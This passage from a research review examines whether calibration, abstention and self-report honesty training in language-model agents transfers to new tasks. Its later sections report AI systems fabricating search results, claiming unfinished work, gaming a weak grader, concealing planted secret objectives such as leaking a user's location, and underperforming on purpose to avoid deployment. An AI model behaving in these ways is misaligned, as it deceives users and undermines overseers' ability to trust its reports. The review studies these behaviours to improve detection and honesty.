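| Qwen3-4B | Wikipedia | 42.2% → 41.8% | 0.287 → 0.106 | 0.874 → 0.929 |
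| Qwen3-4B | Google | 85.3% → 85.0% | 0.140 → 0.034 | 0.825 → 0.765 |

Every MSCR agent had a lower calibration error on Google than its ordinary counterpart, with almost no loss of accuracy. Xuan and colleagues describe this as "robust generalization" to noisy web settings. But AUROC was worse for two of the three models, so their confidence had become less useful for choosing which answers to check.

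The live web was also the easier environment. The smallest model's accuracy more than doubled, presumably because Google covers far more than a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Easier questions reduce calibration error even when an agent's habits stay the same. If the ordinary 3B agent was overconfident throughout, its average confidence barely changed, from about 96% on Wikipedia to 97% on Google. Its ECE still fell by almost two thirds because many more of its confident answers were right.

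The error falls from 0.610 for the ordinary 3B agent on Wikipedia to 0.175 for the MSCR agent on Google. If we count the switch to Google first, it removes 0.397 and calibration training removes another 0.038. If we count the training first, it removes 0.418 and the switch removes only 0.017. The order matters because both changes reduce confident wrong answers, so whichever we count first accounts for most of the reduction.

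The relevant figure for transfer is how much the training lowers ECE on Google. The reduction was 0.038 for the 3B model, 0.028 for the 7B model and 0.106 for the 4B model, or 9%, 10% and 59% of the reduction for the same models on Wikipedia. The two smaller reductions are only two or three times the sampling error expected in an accuracy score on 1,000 questions.

These percentages make the results look slightly worse than they are, since an agent that is usually right has less error to remove. One of the models looks better when compared with a fixed guess. If the MSCR agents had stated their average accuracy on every question, their Brier scores on Google would have been 0.181 for the 3B model, 0.206 for the 7B model and 0.128 for the 4B model. Their actual scores were 0.175, 0.180 and 0.073. The 4B agent's confidence was therefore quite informative despite its lower AUROC, while the 3B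 agent's was barely better than the fixed guess.

The 7B model has the most worrying result. After MSCR training, its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher on Google (0.176) than on Wikipedia (0.150), although it was right far more often on Google. It may have learned a level of caution suited to a sandbox in which it was usually wrong, or it may still have been overconfident, and ECE doesn't distinguish between the two.

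"Robust" therefore seems too strong. Calibration carried over clearly for one model but weakly for the other two. The test also covered only some of the changes an agent would face in the open world. The questions still had short, known answers, the agents still reported confidence in the same field, and nobody had planted misleading pages for them to find. Xuan and colleagues also improved calibration on mathematics by applying MSCR to a code-using agent. This is evidence that the reward works in a second domain, but not that a search agent's calibration carries over to mathematics.

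### Harder questions

*CALIBER* tests the opposite shift, to questions the model finds harder. The model gives its confidence twice. Before reasoning, it estimates how likely it is to solve the problem, and training compares this estimate with the share of its attempts that succeed. After answering, it estimates how likely that answer is to be right, and training compares this second estimate with the outcome. The researchers trained a 7B and a 30B model on mathematics, then tested the second estimate on GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The ECE figures were as follows.

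| Model | Reward | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Ordinary RL | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| 7B | RLCR | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| 7B | CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30B | Ordinary RL | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| 30B | RLCR | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| 30B | CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

CALIBER's improvement over ordinary RL is larger on the unfamiliar sets than on mathematics, because ordinary RL leaves the models confident even when their accuracy falls sharply. On SimpleQA, which the models answered from memory, they were right only about 5% of the time. CALIBER greatly lowered their confidence, but they were still far too confident. A model that stated 5% confidence on every question would have had a Brier score of about 0.05, whereas CALIBER's scores were 0.163 and 0.214.

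Training can also lower a model's confidence without improving how well that confidence separates correct answers from mistakes. On GPQA, the 7B model was less confident overall after CALIBER training, but its AUROC was 0.585, compared with 0.584 before any calibration training.

One of *CALIBER*'s experiments also shows that choosing a model by its sandbox score can favor the one that transfers much worse. The experiment swapped the two training targets, so that the model's first estimate was compared with the individual outcome and its second with the success rate. On mathematics, the 7B model's error was slightly lower with the swapped targets (0.024) than with the normal ones (0.028). On SimpleQA, it was much higher with the swapped targets (0.529) than with the normal ones (0.296).

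We can compare the three studies by asking what share of the ordinary RL agent's calibration error each reward removed.

| Study | Original setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | 92% (HotpotQA) | 54% (six other question sets) |
| *CALIBER*, 7B | 87% (mathematics) | 62–85% (three other question sets) |
| *CALIBER*, 30B | 86% (mathematics) | 58–94% (three other question sets) |
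| Xuan and colleagues, 3B | 69% (Wikipedia search) | 18% (Google search) |
| Xuan and colleagues, 7B | 66% (Wikipedia search) | 14% (Google search) |
| Xuan and colleagues, 4B | 63% (Wikipedia search) | 76% (Google search) |

Calibration training held up better on harder questions than it did for two of the three models on Google. This may be because an agent that is wrong most of the time can remove much of its calibration error by lowering its confidence on every answer. An agent that is right three quarters of the time has the harder task of working out which of its answers are wrong.

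### Confidence stuck at a few values

Calibrated confidence reports require a model to use a range of confidence levels, and many models hardly do. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per question from three models on a large set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones.

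RL has trouble breaking up these clusters because it learns only from what the model tries. Wang and colleagues write $\pi_i$ for the chance that the model states confidence value $i$, $u_i$ for the average calibration score of that value, and $J$ for the model's average score over all values. The push that training gives to value $i$ is then

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on some type of question, but states 95% confidence on 99% of its attempts and 30% confidence on the rest. Stating 30% scores much better, yet training's push toward it is only 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.106, about 25 times as strong.

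When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell during training, but its AUROC did not rise and it kept reporting only a few confidence values. On their benchmarks, however, RLCR raised average AUROC above the original model's, from 0.719 to 0.824 on mathematics and from 0.657 to 0.694 on eight other sets. But the trained model's confidence adjusted poorly to difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test, MinervaMath, than on MATH-500, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Such a model would also be slow to adjust its confidence if its search results suddenly got better or worse.

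The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model before RL on its own answers, relabeled with a balanced spread of confidence levels, so that RL has more levels to choose from. On the eight datasets outside mathematics, adding CalibSFT before RLCR reduced average calibration error from 0.312 to 0.182 and raised AUROC slightly, from 0.694 to 0.713. CalibSFT alone gave an AUROC of 0.612 on those datasets, lower than the original model's, so the RL stage was still necessary. The study did not test the method on a search agent.

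### Confidence over many steps

An agent on a long task also needs to know, partway through, whether it is making progress. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained agents to state at every step the probability that the whole attempt would succeed, and scored each estimate against the final outcome. The tasks came from three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household chores), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (online shopping).

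In the first experiment, training a 7B model on recorded attempts raised its AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 on TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 on WebShop. But a simple formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so a late step probably belongs to a failure. After Hathidara statistically removed both cues, the trained model's AUROCs were 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained model's were close to chance. So training had taught the agent something beyond its position in the episode, most clearly on WebShop.

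In the second experiment, the agent acted in ALFWorld during training. Across four versions of the reward, its ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning that failure is common. The agent's average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. An agent that had learned to expect failure would be underconfident in an environment where it usually succeeds.

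The first three steps are a better test because the step number carries almost no information that early. AUROC on those steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. But Hathidara found no clear improvement when comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. The agent had become better at recognizing which tasks it tends to fail, but not at telling whether the current attempt was going wrong, which it would need to know before abandoning an unpromising search.

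The same method did improve that ability in TextWorld, raising within-task AUROC by 0.07 over the first three steps. But Hathidara trained the agent separately in TextWorld, so the result doesn't show that confidence learned in one environment carries over to another.

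## Does learning to say "I don't know" carry over to new questions?

A user may repeat an agent's answer even when the agent states only 5% confidence in it. If the agent abstains, there is no answer to repeat. An agent may have reason to abstain because the question leaves out something essential, because it lacks the knowledge to answer, or because nobody can know the answer yet. An agent trained to abstain for one of these reasons may not abstain for the others.

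*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, on 20 datasets covering unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. Abstention varied widely with the reason for abstaining, from near-perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost nonexistent on a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Two models trained to reason in writing abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and they often expressed doubt in their reasoning before giving a definite answer anyway. The researchers hadn't trained the models to abstain, so these results describe default behavior.

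### Training a model to abstain

One method is to test a model on questions with known answers, then fine-tune it to reply "I don't know" to the ones it got wrong. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) reports that earlier training of this kind made models more accurate on the questions they still answered, but less accurate across all questions.

The other method is RL on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, with a reward for refusing the unanswerable ones. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *When Silence Is Golden* that this can go wrong in both directions. They trained small models on TimeQA, a set of questions about passages where the answer depends on the date. For example, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre when asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, although the question has no correct answer. A correct refusal earned 1 point during training.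 Answering an answerable question earned up to 2 points, depending on how closely the answer matched the known one. Refusing an answerable question or answering an unanswerable one earned nothing.

When 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, the model largely ignored the option to abstain. When the researchers raised the share to 50%, it abstained on everything. The reward offers a plausible explanation. Let $u$ be the share of unanswerable questions and $s$ the model's average score when it answers the others. Always answering earns $(1-u)s$ and always refusing earns $u$, so refusing everything pays better when

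$$s < \frac{u}{1-u}$$

When 12.4% of the questions are unanswerable, the limit is 0.14, which even a weak model can beat. When 50% are unanswerable, the limit is 1, half the maximum score. A model that could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones would score higher than one that always answers or always says "I don't know", but a small model may settle on one of those policies before it learns the difference.

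Liang and colleagues avoided both extremes by using a different reward and making 30% of the questions unanswerable. On answerable questions, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal −1. On unanswerable questions, refusing earned 0.3, and correctly explaining what was missing earned another 0.7. A model that refused every question would therefore average at most $0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 1 = -0.4$ per question. When they removed the penalty for refusing answerable questions, the share of those questions the model refused rose from 20.4% to 36.2%.

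Even with the penalty, training the model to abstain lowered its accuracy on answerable questions. Abstain-R1 got 57.2% of them right, compared with 67.5% for a model given the same training without unanswerable questions. But Abstain-R1 refused 68.1% of unanswerable questions, while the other model refused only 4.4%.

### Three studies that seem to disagree

Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is difficult to generalize to new domains. But Liang and colleagues report that it improves on two benchmarks not used in training, and Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, report that training on a single arithmetic problem transfers to history and graduate-level science.

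Li and Gu's problem is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call when the price drops to $0.20 per minute after 16 minutes, but the price of the first 16 minutes is missing. They made two copies of a model and told one to answer if the question was answerable and abstain otherwise. The other copy attempted the problem without this instruction, and they trained it to make word choices closer to the instructed copy's. This took ten updates, each based on 32 attempts.

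The table shows how each study's training changed refusals on its test questions. Each SQuAD question is about a passage that may not contain the answer, and Abstain-QA is a multiple-choice set.

| Study and model | Training | Test | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 1.5B | RL on TimeQA | SQuAD | 83% → 1% | 1,047 → 4 questions |
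| Zhou and colleagues, 1.5B | Fine-tuning on TimeQA | SQuAD | 83% → 69% | 1,047 → 665 questions |
| Zhou and colleagues, 7B | Fine-tuning on TimeQA | SQuAD | 13% → 69% | 19 → 330 questions |
| Liang and colleagues, 3B | Fine-tuning, then RL | Abstain-QA | 30% → 40% | 15% → 17% |
| Li and Gu, 4B | One payphone problem | Seven sets of questions | 47% → 86% | 0% → 3% |

After Zhou and colleagues' RL, the model went from refusing most of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD to refusing almost none. The type of question can't explain this drop, because SQuAD and TimeQA both ask about passages that may lack the answer.

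The training method explains more. The same 1.5B model kept most of its correct refusals after fine-tuning on the same source of questions. But Liang and colleagues also used RL, and their model refused more unanswerable questions afterwards, so RL does not always remove the habit. A reward that made guessing worthwhile is the more likely cause. Zhou and colleagues' model had not learned to abstain reliably even in its sandbox. On the harder half of TimeQA, it answered more of the unanswerable questions after RL than after fine-tuning. Their RL experiment is therefore a poor test of transfer, because the model had little habit of abstaining to carry over.

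Counting only refusals of unanswerable questions can also mislead. The untrained 1.5B model looks cautious by that measure, but nearly half of its refusals were of answerable questions. Liang and colleagues' result on SelfAware, their other unseen benchmark, has the same weakness. They report that refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, but not how often the model refused answerable ones.

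A fairer measure subtracts the refusal rate on answerable questions from the rate on unanswerable ones. This difference rose by 57.1 percentage points on Liang and colleagues' own test, which comes from the same collections as their fine-tuning examples. It rose by 8.6 points on Abstain-QA, so about 15% of the benefit carried over, much less than the headline result suggests.

Li and Gu have stronger evidence that their model learned something general, not just to distrust questions about payphones. The improvement vanished when they restored the missing price to the payphone problem and trained on that version. Training instead on a request to answer "a general question", with no question attached, raised overall accuracy from 66.9% to 83.2%.

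However, their test sets differ more in subject than in the reason for abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues made the science and mathematics questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, a defect much like the missing phone price. So the model learned to notice missing information in new subjects, but it might still accept a false premise or guess at a fact it doesn't know.

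Transfer was probably also easier because the models could already do much of what training asked of them. Without any training, Li and Gu's instruction raised the 4B model's refusals of unanswerable questions from 47% to 75%. On Liang and colleagues' own test, five worked examples in the prompt raised their starting model's refusals from 9.4% to 59.2%. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) identifies an internal signal of unanswerability in ten models, both on questions with no definitive answer and on questions with missing evidence.

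Li and Gu's model had a similar signal. Training barely changed the signal but made the model much more likely to act on it. Before training, the model's written reasoning identified the problem on 316 of 404 unanswerable questions, but the model still answered 42.7% of those. After training, its reasoning identified the problem on 356, and it answered only 4.5% of those.

### When the question is fine but the model doesn't know

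None of this training clearly teaches a model to admit when it doesn't know something. Liang and colleagues' reward discourages it. If a question is answerable but too hard for the model, a wrong guess scores 0 and "I don't know" scores −1, so a model that recognizes such a question should guess.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) instead gives a reward $c$ for abstaining, between 0.2 and 0.8, and tells the model how risky a wrong answer is. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, abstaining has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below $c$, whatever the reason. The resulting model abstains on both defective questions and very hard ones, but the method doesn't teach it to tell them apart. A user would want to know which kind they had asked, so that they could add the missing detail to a defective question or look for a better source on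 a hard one.

The evidence is discouraging for questions where the model simply doesn't know a fact. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried several changes to RL on Qwen3-14B and found no consistent gains. A separate component trained to choose which answers to release worked better than filtering them by the model's confidence. On TriviaQA, it raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. But on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, it scored worse than refusing every question.

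A search agent that doesn't know an answer should usually look for it first, and none of these studies tested that on the live web. Liang and colleagues say they don't know how well their model's habit would transfer to settings with tools. Search-R1's training gives some reason for concern, because it made the starting model much less likely to abstain when the evidence was missing.

### Saying one thing and doing another

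An agent can also report its uncertainty accurately and then ignore it. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared the confidence of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with what the models did next. The researchers measured confidence in several ways, including asking each model directly and reading the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

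In the first experiment, the models bet on real forecasting questions after seeing the market's odds. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its confidence implied, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. Most of the models had bet well on a fair coin, so they understood the task. Market odds are evidence, so a model might sensibly change its mind on seeing them, but the prompt stressed that the models should bet according to their beliefs.

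The second experiment is closer to an agent's ordinary work. The models answered trivia questions and, if unsure, could use a search tool that was described to them as reliable. Most searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but some combinations of model and confidence measure showed almost no relationship. In the third experiment, Pal and colleagues told the models that their answers were wrong. The models sometimes abandoned answers they were confident in and defended answers they were unsure of.

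Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent in their behavior. Across the experiments, calibration had an average correlation with consistent behavior of only 0.17, compared with 0.51 for task performance, though both figures are imprecise because they come from only seven models. The weak correlation may also mean that the confidence measures poorly reflect whatever drives a model's choices. The results describe older models' defaults, but they are a reason not to assume that training an agent to report calibrated confidence will make it search when it should.

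### Evidence that only looks informative

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* tests AI agents on questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as whether a stock will close higher in ten trading days. The agents could give a probability, search the web or decline. Across 12 frontier models, they gave a probability in 6.5% of cases when shown only the question, and in 54.0% when also shown a professional-looking panel of market indicators.

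A fuller panel made the models more likely to give a probability, even when its numbers were false. In a separate experiment on 24 price questions, they gave one 24.5% of the time with a short panel, 37.6% with a fuller one, and 36.8% when every number on the fuller panel was false. Three Claude models accounted for most of the increase, while three other models answered almost regardless of the evidence and four never answered.

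The 54.0% figure overstates the problem, because most of the probabilities were close to 50%. Counting only those at least 15 points away from 50% lowers it to 7.5%. An answer of "53%" is arguably an honest expression of uncertainty. Still, the answers were slightly worse than always saying 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 against 0.250. The models also seemed able to recognize unpredictable questions. When told to judge first whether a question was knowable, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time, and then gave a probability in only 0.4% of those cases.

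The study then fine-tuned a 3B model on 540 synthetic cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Some unanswerable cases included an irrelevant panel and were matched with cases in which the panel settled the question. On the original 40 stock questions, the trained model never gave a probability, whatever evidence it saw. However, the main comparison is with the frontier models, not with an untrained copy of the 3B model.

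The habit also carried over to questions about cryptocurrency prices, sports and weather. The table gives the percentage of unknowable questions the model declined minus the percentage of answerable ones it declined, across six training runs.

| Domain | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 62 to 100 |
| Sports | 83 to 100 |
| Weather | 75 to 100 |

Two shortcuts could have produced these scores. The first is that the training set included 24 sports questions, but removing them left the sports results almost unchanged. The second is more serious: every unknowable question in the three domains contained the word "will" and no answerable one did, so a model could have scored perfectly by declining whenever it saw that word. In a further test, the model declined no answerable questions about the future, such as whether a timer would ring before the hour, and declined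 every unknowable question about the present, such as what a covered die shows. It was therefore not simply declining questions in the future tense.

The response format was a bigger problem. When prompted for only a decision and a probability, the model wrote no reasoning, and in one run it could no longer separate the two kinds of question. It usually called the search tool instead of giving a probability, although no search can reveal a future price. But in one run on a slightly smaller training set, it gave a probability for every unknowable cryptocurrency and weather question.

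The study concludes that the habit holds exactly when the format allows reasoning. That is too strong, because another run scored between 83 and 100 in all three domains without any written reasoning. Some of the formats also used different questions. But accuracy on answerable questions fell too, from at least 89% to between 46% and 78%, which suggests the format is a large part of the problem. A developer who tested only the format that allows reasoning would have missed this problem.

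### Which models guess least

The models that know the most facts are not the ones that guess least when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests factual recall and penalizes wrong guesses. On one version of its leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra at high effort had the best overall score, 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort with 43. Claude Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, 67%. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. The three models with the lowest rates were MiniCPM5-1B (1%), G9v3-3B (12%) and G9v3-39A5B (13%).

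A low rate doesn't necessarily show good judgment. MiniCPM5-1B is a tiny model and may have refused most questions. Refusing questions it could have answered would lower a model's rate further.

These figures don't measure transfer either. They don't compare a model trained to abstain with a copy without that training, so a low rate could reflect abstention training or a cautious default. They also cover only answers from memory, and a model that admits ignorance in that setting might still guess after a search returns something that looks like an answer.

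## Does honesty about oneself carry over to new tasks and incentives?

An agent that guesses after a failed search does less harm if it admits that it guessed, but agents don't always admit such things. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) cites two examples from leading developers. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 made up a report of search results that it knew the user could not check, and OpenAI's o3 claimed to have finished tasks it had not done. A user can compare an answer with other sources, but often has to rely on the agent's own account of what it did and what it was trying to achieve.

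### Training a model to admit false answers

*Spilling the Beans* introduced self-report fine-tuning (SRFT), which trains a model on very short conversations. The researchers generated 385 high-school-level questions and wrote two conversations for each, one in which the model answers correctly and one in which it gives a false answer. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations therefore taught it to give false answers about half the time and to admit them when asked.

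The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective alongside the ordinary one. For example, when working as a tutor, the model had to get a suspicious link to the user, and when planning a day trip, it had to share the user's location with an outside email address. The instructions told the model to keep the secret objective confidential. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had any hidden goals.

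They scored the replies with F1, which is 1 if questioning catches every hidden objective and raises no false alarms. The untrained model always denied having a hidden objective, so its score was 0. After SRFT, the average score was 0.98. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the hidden objective's details from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the untrained model.

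The training conversations contained no secret objectives, no tools and no orders to conceal anything, so this is transfer to a very different task. But the agent could confess only by disobeying its instructions, and SRFT made the model less obedient in general. When a developer's instruction conflicted with a user's, the model followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72%. The researchers think this lower obedience contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.

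The scoring also counts a confession as correct whenever the agent's instructions contained a secret objective, even if the agent failed to achieve it. So the result is better evidence that the agent will disclose its instructions than that it will describe its own conduct accurately. Training did not improve that conduct, since the agent remained about as good at completing its secret objectives and evading the monitor.

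### Why teach a model to lie first?

Oddly, SRFT lost most of its benefit when the researchers put false answers into the conversations but trained the model only on its admissions. Detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and questioning recovered no details on any of them.

A likely reason is that GPT-4.1 was already honest about simple factual errors, so the training had no dishonesty to correct. Training it only to give false answers, with no admissions, lowered the accuracy of its later self-reports from 99% to 72%. So the false answers seem to create a dishonest habit, which the admissions then correct.

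For the training to help, the admissions also have to match what the model believes. The researchers collected very hard questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training the model to say, correctly, that those answers were false removed most of the benefit, while training it to say they were true, as it apparently believed, restored much of it. This fits the definition of honesty as saying what one believes.

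Teaching a model to give false answers has an obvious drawback, which Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) measured and tried to avoid by using mistakes that GPT-4.1 really makes. (Tan and Li had also worked on *Spilling the Beans*.) They asked the model each question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, ten times, and kept the questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. They trained separate copies of the model on these questions. One copy learned to confess to wrong answers that the original model had never given ("foreign" mistakes), and another learned to confess to wrong answers that the original model had given.

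| Measure | Untrained | Trained on own mistakes | Trained on foreign mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to factual questions GPT-4.1 normally gets right | 9% | 11% | 48% |
| Confession score under orders to conceal mistakes | 5 | 5 | 48 |

To measure confession, Chaurasia and colleagues presented an answer as the model's own, told the model to argue for it and hide any mistake, and then asked whether it had been truthful. The confession score is the percentage of wrong answers for which the model said it had not been truthful, minus the same percentage for right answers. Without any pressure, the untrained model and both trained copies confessed reliably. When told only to defend the answer, the untrained model stopped confessing, but both trained copies continued. The two trained copies differed only when told to conceal mistakes.

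The gap widened on tasks further from the training data. Chaurasia and colleagues reused the tutoring tasks from *Spilling the Beans*, in which the agent secretly tries to send a link or obtain the user's email address. The copy trained on foreign mistakes admitted its hidden objective almost every time they asked directly, and it was the only copy that reliably did so under open-ended questioning.

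However, the new version got almost half of the factual questions wrong. The original SRFT model had a similar error rate, 43%, so the problem isn't unique to the new version. *Spilling the Beans* found no significant loss on three difficult science and mathematics tests, which were much less like the training questions. The untrained model's error rate is uncertain, because Chaurasia and colleagues report it as 9% but also describe it as essentially zero.

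Neither of the two explanations tested accounts for the difference in transfer. One is that GPT-4.1 believes its own mistakes, so calling them false may not teach it honesty. If so, training on mistakes it makes only occasionally should work better than training on mistakes it makes often. But copies trained on mistakes the model made 13% and 65% of the time, on average, disclosed hidden objectives about equally well, and both did much worse than the copy trained on foreign mistakes.

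The copy trained on its own mistakes disowned its own wrong answers more often than the other copy did (47% against 27%). It doesn't seem to have learned a reflex of disowning whatever it had just said, because that should have made it worse at rejecting wrong answers it would never give, and both copies rejected 89% of those. But its greater willingness to disown its own wrong answers didn't carry over to the hidden-objective tasks.

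These results fit better with the idea that training needs some dishonesty to correct. One copy learned to give answers it never believed, which would have made it dishonest, and the confessions would then have corrected that. The other copy repeated its own mistakes, which would not have made it any more dishonest. These results agree with *Spilling the Beans*, even though it reports that the model must train on false answers it produces itself, because the model in that study produced those answers only after training had taught it to.

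If this account is right, SRFT works because of the false answers, so better data won't easily remove the 48% error rate. Chaurasia and colleagues did not test the account directly. Their results come from one model and mostly from one training run per condition, and the checks on their explanations were small.

A less interesting possibility is that training on another model's answers changes a model more than training on its own. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia falsely under a particular instruction, using either its own false answers or another model's. When they gave the same instruction with unrelated questions, the version trained on its own answers gave harmful or hostile replies 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the version trained on another model's. The same difference appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B.

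Developers can avoid the factual errors by keeping the honest model separate from the working one. In *Spilling the Beans*, an SRFT copy answered questions about tasks that ordinary GPT-4.1 had carried out. It still detected far more hidden objectives than the untrained model, but it revealed fewer details and was easier to mislead with a decoy objective. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest persona in a small set of extra weights that are switched off during the model's ordinary work. Both approaches may help an auditor, but neither makes the working agent more honest with its user.

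### Correcting lies that a model already tells

If a model already lies in some situations, developers can train it to be honest there without first teaching it to lie. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, compared honesty techniques. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, it covered 32 "model organisms", which are models that researchers make misbehave on purpose in order to study them. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the honesty rate from 27% to 65% across five kinds of test, according to a summary on the DAIR.AI site, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*. The same summary reports that the models could often recognize their own lies when asked separately, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88.

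An improvement from 27% to 65% is large, but it's hard to know whether such models were lying in the first place. A model that has learned to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving looked for evidence of such beliefs in seven families of deliberately trained models and found little in most of them. If a model has come to believe the falsehood, or repeats it as a reflex, training it to say what is true may change its beliefs or reflexes rather than its honesty.

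Casademunt and colleagues avoid part of this problem by studying falsehoods that nobody created for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. Qwen3 models often answer questions about these topics falsely but occasionally answer truthfully, so they have evidently learned some of the facts. The researchers wrote 90 test questions and checked the models' answers against more than 1,500 facts.

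They then fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics. In some examples, the model answered honestly despite instructions that encouraged deception. In others, it confessed to deceiving the user earlier. With ten attempts at each question, the smaller model revealed 73% of the facts after this training, up from 26%. The training data did not contain those facts, so the model must already have known them. The larger model also improved, but by less.

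This is good evidence that honesty training can carry over to real falsehoods on new topics. But fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary chat examples, also made the models more truthful, so honesty training in particular accounts for only part of the rise from 26% to 73%. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that almost any further training may partly undo the censorship. That can't be the whole explanation, because the honesty examples worked better than Alpaca, and training on Alpaca's questions with answers written by a DeepSeek model made the models less honest. None of the techniques tested removed every falsehood.

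The rates are weak evidence about ordinary use because the researchers started with 960 questions and kept those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. The questions were also about history and politics, and a model that becomes more truthful about topics such as Tiananmen Square may still falsely claim to have run a test.

### A separate reward for confessing

In OpenAI's confession method, a system message asks the model to report on its own conduct after it has answered. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the report only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the original answer. The model can therefore admit to cheating without losing the reward it got by cheating (OpenAI, *How confessions can keep language models honest*, 2025).

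The grader can still make mistakes, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that confessing should be the easiest way to score well. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. It earns more reward on average by trying to fool them. When it has to report on its work, a false denial might also fool the grader half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and the grader can easily check. If the grader accepts a true confession more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than lying.

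OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the grader, which was bad at counting, often accepted them. Yet the confessions became more accurate during training, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

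The researchers also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess, then tested it on tasks that were unlike its training and designed to provoke cheating, hallucination and other misbehavior. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all responses, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If the model had broken its instructions in a fifth of its responses, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those cases.

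Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to state plainly that it had failed to meet an objective, whereas before it more often said it was unsure. That is useful, but it looks more like an improvement in thoroughness than a reduction in lying. OpenAI also found that most missed confessions came from confusion rather than an attempt to mislead. If the untrained model rarely lied in its reports, the training had little dishonesty to correct, and we can't learn from these tests whether it would work on a model that lied more often.

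In one test, the model gave a full confession less often after training than before. It had been told that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most of the cases that Barak and colleagues inspected, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%.

The argument that honesty is easiest also depends on the grader's ability to catch false denials. A commenter on the forum post *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* accepts the argument for current models but doubts it will hold for much more capable ones. If a model reports that nothing is wrong, checking that report can be as hard as checking the original work. A model that can predict which lies the grader will miss has less reason to confess.

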